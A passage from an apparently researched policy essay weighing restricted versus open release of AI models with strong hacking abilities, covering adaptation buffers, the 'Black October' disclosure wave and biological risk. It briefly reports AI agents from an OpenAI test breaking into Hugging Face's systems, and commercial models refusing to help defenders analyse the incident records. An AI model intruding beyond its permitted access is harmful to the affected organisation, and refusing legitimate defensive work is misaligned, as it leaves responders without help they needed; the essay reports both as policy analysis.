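The Mythos case partly supports Toner. Anthropic held back its model on its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks. Epoch AI judges GPT-5.5 much weaker than Mythos Preview at developing attacks, but it was still ahead of the earlier trend. Moonshot was free to publish Kimi's weights. Binding rules that covered all three companies might have extended the delay. They would have needed China's agreement, which is hard to get, though Moonshot's decision to weaken its own model suggests that Chinese developers share some of the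 concern.

### Using the delay to adapt

Toner would rather treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for the capability to spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such preparations into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. For cyberattacks on hospitals, for example, the police could shut down criminal hacking services, and hospitals could install security updates promptly and restore patients' records from backups after an attack.

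Leading developers can help because they see new capabilities first. Heim and Pilz recommend that these developers warn governments and use their more advanced models to build defences before weaker models can do harm, which is roughly what Anthropic attempted. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted reports of flaws, decides which are most urgent and passes them to people who can act on them. Commey notes that Gold Eagle has begun work but has published no figures on how quickly the flaws are repaired.

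The weakness of this approach is that people may not use the extra time well. Anthropic's partners included some of the richest companies in the world, but many of the remaining repairs fell to open-source maintainers, who had far less money. The organisations that have to install the repairs face the same difficulty. A power company with old equipment might need years to replace it, and would then be unlikely to finish in time. Adaptation is therefore expensive, and much of the money has to go to organisations that had no part in creating the problem.

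### Releasing models to strengthen defenders

Some researchers would release the model to everyone. Volunteers and small companies know their own software better than an AI company does, and they can run an open-weight model without sending private data to anyone. They can also use it for work that a hosted model refuses to do.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran into such refusals in July 2026 after AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into its systems. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the records contained real attack material, so the staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The incident shows that safeguards can block defenders in an emergency, though Commey observes that it doesn't show that open release would have prevented the break-in. Providers could partly solve this by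 approving emergency teams in advance.

Open weights also give small defenders only limited help. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so most hospitals would have to pay a hosting company. They would also need staff to act on what the model found.

Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had already crossed the same threshold, with little public sign of harm more than a month after its release. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model at the level of Mythos 5, which casts some doubt on whether GLM-5.3 had crossed that threshold, although the two judgements rest on different evidence.

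A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" may be too mild a word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software. He still thinks some warnings were exaggerated, such as a podcast host's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals got the model. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and he thinks open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders.

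A wave of disclosures means that people are finding dangerous flaws, but many of those people are defenders who intend to repair them. VulnCheck knew of only two cases in which attackers had exploited any of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. A better test would compare the number of successful attacks and the damage they did with what would have happened without the new models, but nobody has a good estimate of the difference.

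A more basic problem with Lambert's comparison with April is that the largest software companies had been searching their products with Mythos Preview for months by the time Zhipu released GLM-5.3. An open release in April would have given attackers the same tool before those companies had done any of that work. The calm after GLM-5.3 might therefore mean that Mythos was never very dangerous, or that the restricted release worked. The small number of recorded repairs makes the second explanation less convincing for open-source software, but it is weak evidence about the private products of Apple or Microsoft.

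### Capabilities that favour attackers

The disagreement depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack with a capability compared with defending against it. Defenders have some advantages in software. A developer can search its own code for flaws before selling it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Over time, a better model could leave attackers with fewer flaws to find.

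Biological threats can't be repaired this way. If AI helped someone make a dangerous disease, researchers would have to develop a treatment or vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it to millions. AI might speed up the design, but trials and manufacturing would still take time. Defenders would also have to prepare for many possible diseases, since an attacker would need only one that worked.

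In Commey's formula, such a defence has a very low m. If it takes five years on average, m is 0.2. With s at 0.95 and public release after six months, the chance of finishing in time is about 8 percent. Even if the developer never released the model, the chance would be only 17 percent, because adversaries would probably find a substitute first. A government could then help most by making substitutes harder to find, so the argument for non-proliferation is much stronger here than in software.

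Developers can restrict biology separately from other subjects. According to VKTR, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it planned a programme to give some biomedical researchers a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the protections against hacking. This lets a few people work on treatments without giving everyone the same help, but this control lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model.

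Heim and Pilz recommend that governments watch for capabilities that favour attackers and prepare early to delay their spread, if necessary by controlling access to compute more tightly. They note that some specialised biology models need little compute to train, so controls on large training runs would miss them. Against these models, governments would have to rely on measures that work against many diseases at once, such as screening orders for custom DNA, detecting outbreaks early and keeping stocks of protective equipment. These measures can take years to set up, so a government that started only after a dangerous model appeared would probably be too late.
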